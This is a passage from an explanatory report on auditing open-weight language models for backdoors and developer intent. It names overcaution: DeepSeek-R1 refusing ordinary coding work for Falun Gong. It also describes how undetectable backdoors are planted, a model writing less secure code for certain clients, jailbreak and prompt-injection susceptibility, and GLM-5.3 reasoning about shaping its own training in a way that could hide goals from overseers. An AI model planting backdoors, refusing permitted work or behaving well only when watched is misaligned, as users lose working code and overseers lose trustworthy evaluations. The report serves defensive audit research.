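A company could not fix this by repeating the review. Bulut had GPT-6 Astra review 31 pages a second time, and it gave each page the same verdict as before. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, a researcher would need to review about 3,500 clean updates without a false alarm.

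The flags are still useful for deciding what to examine next. A flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to nearly 4%, and it comes with a specific claim, such as "replaces .test with .invalid", that an engineer can check in the code the model writes. Flags are much more likely to be correct when there is already reason for suspicion. If 1 in 10 updates from a supplier were backdoored, about 81% of flags would be correct.

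### Using the difference as an alarm

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the same kind of subtraction to monitor a model in use. Their method, Weight Watch, takes the 20 strongest directions of change from each of two matrices in every layer. The monitor measures how closely the model's activations line up with each direction and records the highest and lowest values so far. It flags any conversation that produces a value outside this range, then widens the range to include that value.

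The false positive rate falls as traffic accumulates. If conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the latest of n sets a new high on a given direction is 1/n, and the chance of a new low is the same. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t / n

With 1,000 directions and a million conversations, that is 0.2%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of the conversations that contained the trigger, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also turn up in ordinary conversations and had already widened the monitor's normal range.

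The monitor needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, the results ranged from perfect detection to little better than chance. Like a probe, it reacts only when someone uses the trigger, so it can't help an auditor who has to approve the model beforehand.

They also used the directions to find out what fine-tuning had taught OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, three popular models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They ran a million conversations through the models and looked at which conversations lined up most strongly with each direction. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the others had one or two each. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to suitable prompts, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and about 2–4% of it was political, yet none of OLMo's directions was labelled as political.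 So even if no direction matches a topic, an auditor can't conclude that the topic was absent from the data.

### Judging a model without a clean copy

A backdoored model is much easier to identify when it can be compared with a clean one. In an earlier pilot by Bulut, a language model that could run its own analysis code picked the backdoored model out of a pair in all 17 cases. When it assessed each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17. It often detected the changed output but did not classify it as a backdoor without finding a trigger.

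In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could work out what small networks did by reading their raw weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated some of this work and tried it on audits in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two language models as plain text, with no means of running code, and told it that one was poisoned. Each model had 190 million weights, and the poisoned one wrote gibberish after a trigger word.

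GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs when the poison was spread throughout training. When the researchers added the poison afterwards, by fine-tuning the clean model, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. With pairs of adapters for a model with 0.8 billion weights, GPT-6 Astra picked the one trained to lie or run scams in 23 of 32 cases, but it did no better than chance when one adapter of the pair had a backdoor.

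It never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour, even in the ten perfect runs. In those runs, it noticed that some very rare tokens had clearly been trained in one model but looked untouched in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. A backdoor that produced normal sentences would not leave that clue.

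Two studies used no comparison model. Bulut summarises one in which GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audited single checkpoints, and could inspect the weights and run the model. The checkpoints were variants of three base models with 8 to 31 billion weights. In 114 of them, the researchers had planted a backdoor by editing a few hidden units in the last layer. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of these and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public checkpoints, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. Both false positive rates are low, but GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 checkpoints, so it never cleared a model. All the backdoors were also of one kind, and training might not produce such a concentrated change.

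In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the weights of other networks. They taught it to answer questions about thousands of tiny networks with harmless defects, such as hidden units that never switch on. Then they tested it on backdoored networks, which it had not seen in training. It detected 94% of standard backdoors at a false positive rate of 20%. At those rates, if 1 network in 1,000 were backdoored, fewer than 1 in 200 of the networks it flagged would have a backdoor.

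The trained reader detected a fainter backdoor better than simple statistics computed from the weights. The best hand-made statistic was slightly better on the standard backdoor, with an AUC of 0.93 against the reader's 0.89, but it fell below chance on the fainter version, where the reader still reached 0.77. These networks had only about 2,000 weights each, though. A model with 27 billion weights is more than 13 million times larger, and Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that feeding in all the weights becomes impractical beyond a few million.

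| Method | Weights in the models tested | Clean model needed for comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Page of weight changes (Bulut) | 270 million, with a small trial at 1 billion | Yes, a trusted base model and clean updates made from it |
| Weight Watch (Zhong and Raghunathan) | 7–8 billion in the open-ended audits | Yes, a trusted base model |
| Weights read as plain text (Goworek and colleagues) | 190 million, and adapters for a model with 0.8 billion | Yes, the other model or adapter in the pair |
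| Audits of single checkpoints | 8–31 billion | No, but the auditor could run the model |
| Weight Oracles (Kabra and colleagues) | About 2,000 | No |

The last column matters most to anyone who downloads a new model from a developer they don't trust. Even if the developer also publishes the base model, both files come from the same company. Write θ for the base weights as they would have been without a backdoor, b for the change that a backdoor planted in pretraining makes to them, and f for the effect of later fine-tuning. Subtracting the published base model then gives roughly

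(θ + b + f) − (θ + b) = f

and the backdoor cancels out. A firm that buys an adapted version of Qwen can use subtraction to check what the adapter's maker did, but not what Alibaba did. The same is true of Nvidia's or Mistral's own models. For those, an auditor has to rely on methods that need no clean copy, such as single-checkpoint audits or Microsoft's scanner for triggers.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

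Better tools might close some of these gaps, but any tool has mathematical limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the model reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

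Their first proof concerns an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs. It uses digital signatures, the same technique developers use to sign model files. The company treats part of each application as a message and part as a possible signature, and adds a small circuit to the model that checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit reverses the model's decision; otherwise the decision stands. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, and an auditor without the key could find one only by forging it. The proof works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

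An auditor with the weights might notice the added circuit, but would have to forge a signature to find an input that activates it. The auditor could report that the model contains something suspicious but could not demonstrate what it does.

The second proof covers an auditor who has everything: the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that makes its decision by the formula

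h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer chooses the gᵢ so that, for a secret key k, every product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(a + π) = −cos(a), every term changes sign, so the sum changes sign and the decision flips.

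Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can tell these gᵢ from honestly generated random numbers unless it can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them. The trainer can use the agreed data and procedure and tamper only with the random numbers.

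### How far the proofs reach

The second proof covers networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights stays random. Developers of language models train many layers, including the first, on trillions of tokens. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive this kind of training.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also found a weakness in the 2022 construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network more effectively than the key does, so the key gives its owner no real benefit. Their construction fixes this and works for deep networks. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, no test, however much computing power it has, can tell a backdoored network from one without a backdoor with an advantage much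 greater than √(m/n). When n is 10,000 times m, this limit is about 1%, ignoring some smaller factors.

However, the first layer must again be random and frozen, and the later layers must never magnify or shrink differences too much. The secret also has a narrower use, letting its owner change an input drastically while the output stays almost the same. That could get a forbidden image past a filter, but it would not make a chatbot recommend a certain company.

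Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that developers scramble every finished model, backdoored or not, with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. Among scrambled models, a backdoored one looks like any other. But developers of open-weight models release unscrambled networks, and the technique is far too slow for models as large as theirs. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

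*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned data cannot use a trigger whose rule is too hard for a defender to learn from examples. The attacker has to teach the model to recognise the trigger. Suppose that takes 1,000 examples, some with the trigger and some without, each labelled accordingly. A defender who has 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well.

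Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers that depended on a secret key. With a simple key, both the attacker and the defender succeeded. With a key that made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. No set-up let the attacker succeed while the defender failed.

The result assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor of a new model normally lacks. It covers working out the trigger's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't apply to someone who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers. So an outsider who plants text on web pages can't install a cryptographic lock, but the proof doesn't rule out one installed by a developer who controls the whole process.

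*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) reports a more general result that fits this pattern. When computing power is limited and the attacker's trigger must work for a randomly chosen input, defending against a backdoor is easier than learning the model's task from scratch. But defence becomes impossible for networks complex enough to hide a scrambled program. Large language models may well be that complex in principle, though nobody has shown that ordinary training could produce such a program inside one.

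No one has proved whether a model like Qwen or Llama could contain an undetectable backdoor after normal training. A search of the weights that finds nothing is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the search is known to find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) looks for ways to remove backdoors without detecting them, much as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

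Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, so that results wrap around like hours on a clock. P gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and nobody knows which. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

The u's cancel, so the answer should be x + y. P has worked only on three scrambled sums, so the result no longer depends on whether P is wrong about x + y. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the most common answer is right at least 99% of the time.

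Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to prediction. Suppose the correct answers lie close to a linear function, as they might for a simple price estimate. To get a safe answer for one input, the user picks two random inputs on a straight line through it, queries the model on those two, and extrapolates from their answers to the original input. The user repeats this several times and takes the median. An attacker who corrupted the model's answer for the original input gains nothing, because the user never queries the model on it. The method needs neither the weights nor any knowledge of the backdoor.

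It does need the model to be accurate on average, which the user can check with a sample. It also needs the right answers to follow a simple, known kind of pattern. The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees, and they require inputs spread evenly over a known range. Questions to a chatbot have no such structure. For example, there is no known way to replace a request to summarise a contract with several random requests and combine the replies into the summary. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary.

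The 2022 paper examines two other remedies. The first is to add random noise to the input and average the model's answers, so that a small change can't flip the decision. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and too much noise ruins the answers. The second is to train the model a little further. The paper shows how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but further training by gradient descent never alters it, which leaves any backdoor in place. The owner would notice, though, that fine-tuning had no effect.

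### Thompson's compiler

Software engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a sabotaged compiler. A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson's version inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Whenever it compiled a new copy of the compiler, it inserted the malicious code into that copy. Thompson could then delete the malicious code from the source. People reading the source would find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the sabotaged compiler would reproduce the backdoor.

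In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, this final version should match it bit for bit. The second compiler doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

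The comparison with AI works well in one respect, which is that checking the training data and code does not guarantee that the weights are clean, just as checking source code does not guarantee that the machine code is. The loan model is an example, because its data and training procedure were clean but the tampered random numbers gave it a backdoor. Subliminal learning also resembles Thompson's trick, because a hidden trait passes from one model to the next.

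But auditors of AI models usually can't apply Wheeler's countermeasure, because they rarely have the training data and code. Even with both, a mismatch would prove little. Compilers can produce exactly the same file every time, but two honest training runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights almost everywhere. To get an exact match, an auditor would have to reproduce the random numbers, the order of the data and even the rounding errors of the original hardware. Weights are also harder to read than machine code. A single weight means nothing by itself, whereas each machine instruction has a defined meaning, so a patient expert could find Thompson's trick in the compiled file.

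To guard against tampered random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the numbers or that several parties generate them together. This works when the customer also chooses the data and the training method and is only renting computers, but the developer of an open-weight model makes all of these choices itself.

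## What a model reveals about its developer's aims

An auditor can find a hidden behaviour by running the model or studying its weights, but still has to explain how it got there. Measuring what a model tends to do is fairly simple, while the developer's reasons are something the auditor has to infer.

### From behaviour to intent

Let B be the behaviour, and let I be the hypothesis that the developer deliberately trained the model to show it. By Bayes' rule,

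P(I | B) / P(not I | B) = [P(I) / P(not I)] × [P(B | I) / P(B | not I)]

The first fraction on the right is the auditor's odds of intent before seeing the behaviour. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the behaviour is with and without intent. If the ratio is 1, the behaviour is no evidence of intent, however harmful it is.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a company trained its model to praise the company's own products, and then finds that the model does praise them. If deliberate training would produce this praise 90% of the time, and press releases in the web data would produce it 60% of the time, the praise is 1.5 times as likely under deliberate training, and the probability of intent rises only to 14%. Suppose the auditor instead finds that the model gives the same stock refusal whenever a user names a competitor. If that has a probability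 of 50% under deliberate training and 1% otherwise, it is 50 times as likely under deliberate training, and the probability of intent rises to 85%.

These numbers are invented. In practice, P(B | not I) is the hard one to estimate, because it averages over every innocent explanation. An auditor who overlooks a likely innocent explanation will overstate the case for intent.

A developer that trains a model to obey a censorship law does so deliberately, but the resulting behaviour reflects what the government wants and may reveal nothing about the company's own aims. An auditor should therefore separate the claim that a developer trained a behaviour deliberately from any claim about why it did so.

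Some behaviours have no evident purpose. *Hawkish AI?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, tested how language models advise on foreign policy decisions such as whether to escalate a crisis. DeepSeek-V3 tended to give hawkish advice that favoured escalation. A foreign ministry would want to know that before using the model. But neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government has an obvious reason to want foreign officials to escalate, so the finding is very weak evidence that the behaviour was deliberate.

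### The pressures on developers

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The American security company CrowdStrike outlines these rules in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

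A security standard issued in 2024 adds pass marks. A provider must keep a list of at least 500 questions its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. Another list contains questions the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse at most 5% of these. To pass, a developer therefore has to make its model give acceptable answers to some sensitive questions rather than refuse them all.

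The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only published weights for foreigners would fall outside them. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all run services there, and training one model for both markets is simpler. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have some political discipline built into the weights at release.

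In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) concluded that DeepSeek "covertly manipulates the results it presents to align with CCP propaganda", and that Chinese law requires this. But if a published law requires the manipulation, it mainly shows that DeepSeek obeys the law, which a company can do without any wish to influence Americans.

American developers also face political pressure. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, which gives companies that want government contracts a reason to adjust their models' political answers. Meta had already announced a similar effort in April 2025, when it released the open-weight Llama 4. It said that leading language models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove this bias. Meta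 reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on contested political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and gave answers with a strong political lean half as often. Without that announcement, an auditor who noticed the change could easily have attributed it to new training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave. These save an auditor some guesswork, but they change often. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* quotes OpenAI as saying that its Model Spec looks "0-3 months ahead of the present", and Anthropic as saying that it expects important changes to its constitution for Claude. An auditor has to find the version that applied when the developer trained the model. Even that version is only the developer's account of its aims. If the model departs from it, the training may have failed, or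 the developer may have had an aim that the document left out.

An outsider could also mistake caution about liability or sales for a political choice. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive treats AI software as a product, so developers who sell there have a reason to train their models to refuse advice that could injure someone. A company that sells mainly to other businesses, as Mistral does, has a reason to avoid answers that would embarrass its customers.

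### What the American government has measured

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published the best-known tests of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The ratio would be the same whether the rates were 4% and 1% or 80% and 20%, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

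CAISI's later report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model from Moonshot AI, is more informative. It used a larger set of questions and measured the average share of CCP talking points that each model's answers agreed with. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of them on average, similar to the share for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The share was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic.

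The gap between languages doesn't show whether Moonshot trained the model to repeat the official line. Censors remove a lot from the Chinese-language web, so a model that learned from it would repeat that line more often in Chinese even without deliberate training. A developer preparing a model for China's security tests would also concentrate on Chinese questions, which could produce the same gap. To separate these explanations, an auditor must compare the model with others from developers who trained on Chinese text but don't have to follow Chinese rules.

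In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed study in PNAS Nexus, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. They were more censored than the other models even when the questions were in English, which is hard to explain by Chinese-language training data alone.

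Refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. According to *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*, the testing company Promptfoo found that DeepSeek-R1 refused or censored about 85% of some 1,360 prompts, but Promptfoo had chosen the prompts to cover sensitive topics.

The way a model refuses can be better evidence of its developer's aims than how often it refuses. When CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, R1 refused 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In some of these cases the reasoning included a note that the group was sensitive and then a detailed plan for the code, but the answer was only "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusal came from the model itself.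 Web pages don't usually contain a detailed plan followed by a stock apology, so this pattern is much more likely if the model was deliberately trained to refuse than if it wasn't. DeepSeek may still not have meant R1 to refuse ordinary programming work, since training a model to refuse political questions about Falun Gong could also make it refuse other requests that mention the group.

CAISI also found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Such weaknesses might be welcome to a government that wanted to spy on foreign users, but they would also result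 if a company spent little on safety training.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) makes neglect look more likely. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded against this model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). If the Chinese government had wanted the country's models to be vulnerable to hijacking, GLM-5.2 would be an odd exception.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so it works for a government that competes with China. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But some of CAISI's findings favour Chinese companies. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American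 model on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI ran the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so outsiders can check its results. The larger risk of bias is in the choice of questions. A test that counts CCP narratives can't detect whether a model repeats the American government's narratives.

CAISI's more recent reports say less about politics. Those on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no results on political answers. The newest, published on 17 September 2026, covers the ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to carry out cyberattacks, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. The political figures for Kimi K2 Thinking are thus a year old, and Moonshot has since released Kimi K3. (NIST, the agency that runs the centre, now calls it CAISSI.)

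### What remains after the refusals are gone

People who download a Chinese model can remove most of its refusals. One popular method, abliteration, compares the model's activations on prompts that it refuses with those on prompts that it answers, and finds the direction r in which they differ most. It then edits each matrix W that writes to the model's running state so that it can no longer write anything in that direction:

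W′ = W − r rᵀW

where r has length 1. The edited model rarely refuses, but the method does nothing to correct what the model says when it answers.

In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues found that versions of DeepSeek treated in this way still steered users towards official positions. They tested models from ten companies, including some that developers had built on top of Chinese models, and found none completely free of such guidance. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often models do this. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns, funded the study.

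The guidance can be subtle. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an Estonian test of DeepSeek. Asked about the killings in Bucha, Ukraine, the model vaguely acknowledged international concern and then added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue." When researchers asked Kimi to recommend programmes that preserve Uyghur culture, it directed them to one with links to Hong Kong and mainland China.

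Fine-tuning can change a model's answers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned to answer questions on censored topics. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller R1 1776 model with 70 billion weights. It answered freely at full precision, but some refusals that matched the CCP's positions came back after quantization. Anyone who relies on such a fix should therefore test the exact file they plan to use.

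A slant that remains after a model's refusals are removed could come from pretraining data full of state media, or from later training to give acceptable answers. If the developer has also released the base model, an auditor can give it the same questions as plain text to complete. If the base model shows the same slant, it probably comes from pretraining. Otherwise, it comes from later training. But even a slant from pretraining may reflect government policy, because developers following the Chinese standard must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

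When a model is derived from another, the auditor also has to ask whose aims it reflects. Colville and colleagues mention local developers in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates who adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or to promote a narrower definition of those rights. A biased answer from such a model could come from the Chinese developer, the local one or both. Fine-tuning on another model's outputs can also pass on traits that neither developer chose.

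### Why DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code

CrowdStrike's main finding concerns the security of the code that models write, and it is much harder to explain than a refusal. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). They tested 121 combinations of these details, including one with none, and ran each task five times per combination, which gave 30,250 responses per model. Another language model rated the security of the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also rated.

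When the prompt had no added details, 19% of R1's responses contained vulnerable code, close to the 16% that Lawfare cites for one Western open model. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the increase is 43%, or about 8 percentage points.

Each combination had 250 responses, so the difference is about 2.2 times its standard error. If the details made no difference and the responses were independent, chance would produce about two increases that large among 120 combinations, so the Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. The pattern is more persuasive because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, all politically sensitive in China.

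In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe flaws. In one, anybody could open the administrator's page without logging in. By CrowdStrike's own account, the comparison website, for a football fan club, also had flaws, though much less serious ones. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* went further, reporting that the flaws disappeared when researchers gave the same request a neutral setting and calling this a "smoking gun".

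CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate these names with something bad, and that this association also affected the code it wrote. This would resemble emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere. A simpler possibility is that R1 used some of its reasoning on whether to help at all, as it did with Falun Gong, which left less for security. The names may also be rare in programming data, and unfamiliar prompts may make the code worse.

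The details of the flaws also count against sabotage. In one example, R1 wrote passwords directly into the code, handled users' input unsafely and produced a program that was not valid PHP, the language CrowdStrike had asked for. A saboteur would want working code with a vulnerability he knows how to exploit, and would presumably want it to appear in more than an extra 8% of responses. Suppose that the probability of such messy results is 5% if there was sabotage and 30% if the flaws are an accidental side effect. The likelihood ratio is then 1 to 6, so an auditor who had thought sabotage a tenth as likely as a side effect should now think it a sixtieth as likely.

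An auditor could test this further by replacing the sensitive names with obscure but harmless ones. If the code got just as bad, unfamiliarity could explain the result. The auditor could also test Western models with the phrase "run by the Islamic State", which was in CrowdStrike's list of details. If they write worse code for that group, a model's bias against a client may affect its code whether or not anyone planned it. A third test is to give R1 other work for Uyghur clients, such as translation or arithmetic. If the flaws in its code are a side effect, R1 should do worse at this work too, whereas sabotage would more likely be confined to security.

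DeepSeek has also released the base model from which it made R1, so an auditor could look for the bias there. If the base model lacked it, the auditor could fine-tune a copy only on political refusals that contained no code. If the copy then wrote insecure code for Tibetan clients, political training alone could explain the bias. CrowdStrike found an even stronger bias in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. That model had a different base, which suggests that R1's answers passed on the bias. If these prompts kept producing the same flaw in working code, and an attacker could exploit it, the case for sabotage would be much stronger.

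Anyone who uses R1 to write software for a Tibetan organisation faces the same risk whatever the cause. The cause matters more when deciding whether to trust DeepSeek's next model.

### What a model writes about its developer's wishes

A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions what its developer wants, but a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research gives auditors a reason to be cautious about treating this as inside information. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that, while reading transcripts of standard tests, they noticed GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoning about how its actions might affect its own training. For example, it sometimes considered that a bad action might be rewarded and so become more common in later models. The test prompts had not mentioned training or future models.

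In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it attributed to its developer. This is poor evidence of what Zhipu actually wanted, because a model can get higher scores during reinforcement learning by guessing what the scorer rewards. Højmark and Newman think the habit of reasoning about what the developer wants probably grew out of such guessing. The guesses can also be wrong. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly identify a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. OpenAI also saw elaborate reasoning about tests and training in its own models, so the habit is not limited to Zhipu or to China.

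The finding also weakens the measurements that any inference about intent has to start from. A model that reasons this way could behave well whenever it believed it was in training, to keep goals its developer would not approve of. Højmark and Newman did not find GLM-5.3 doing this. They recommend looking for such reasoning throughout training, because it could do the most harm then. Outsiders who have only the final weights can't do that unless the developer shares its checkpoints and training transcripts.

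## Training records that outsiders can check

An auditor could answer many more questions with good records of how a model was trained. A few developers publish such records, including the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. But a developer could publish one dataset and train on another, so outsiders also need a way to check that the records are true. Researchers have found checks that catch large omissions using a small fraction of the compute needed for training, though they can still miss a few added documents.

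### What fully open developers publish

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes some of the most complete records. *OLMo* (2024) describes its first language model, released with more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps of training, and tools that show which text the model received at each step. For the models with 7 and 32 billion weights in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 also published the data from the later stages of training, in which the models learned to follow instructions and to reason before answering. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, a set of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 checkpoints, released along with the data and code.

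Switzerland's national model, Apertus, comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich develop it with the Swiss national supercomputing centre. They trained version 1.0 mostly on public collections, such as FineWeb for web pages and StarCoder for code, according to heise online's *Apertus tested*. For version 1.5, released in July 2026, they continued training from the finished weights of version 1.0, using another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and another 2 trillion for the larger one, according to the model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. An auditor of version 1.5 therefore needs the records of both versions. In the card, Swiss AI promised to release the checkpoints and a technical report later, and the report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), came out in October.

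The Swiss developers also accept requests to delete personal data, update their filters in response, and advise users to download new weights every six months. This protects people, but if a developer also removes a text from the published dataset, outsiders can no longer repeat the training run that used it. The developer could leave the text's hash in its place, which would at least show that something had been there.

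### What these models cost and how good they are

Making the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, not counting salaries. Olmicro is much cheaper. Pretraining its smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight newer Nvidia chips, and pretraining its largest takes about a week on 16 such machines.

The fully open models are well behind the best open-weight ones. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the original 70-billion-weight Apertus did much worse in its developers' own tests than open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Version 1.5 is better, but Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus for translation, says it still trails other open-weight models as an agent. One of the company's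 engineers estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The project lead says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 Think 32B in December 2025 and called it the strongest fully open reasoning model. But the Olmo 3 report compares its models with ones such as Qwen 3 32B, which Alibaba released in April 2025 and has since replaced several times. Among small models, Olmicro 2.7B scored 56.5 on Ai2's tests, while SmolLM3 3B scored 56.7 after training on more than twice as many tokens. Because SmolLM3 also belongs to a fully open family, this result doesn't show that open data can match Alibaba's.

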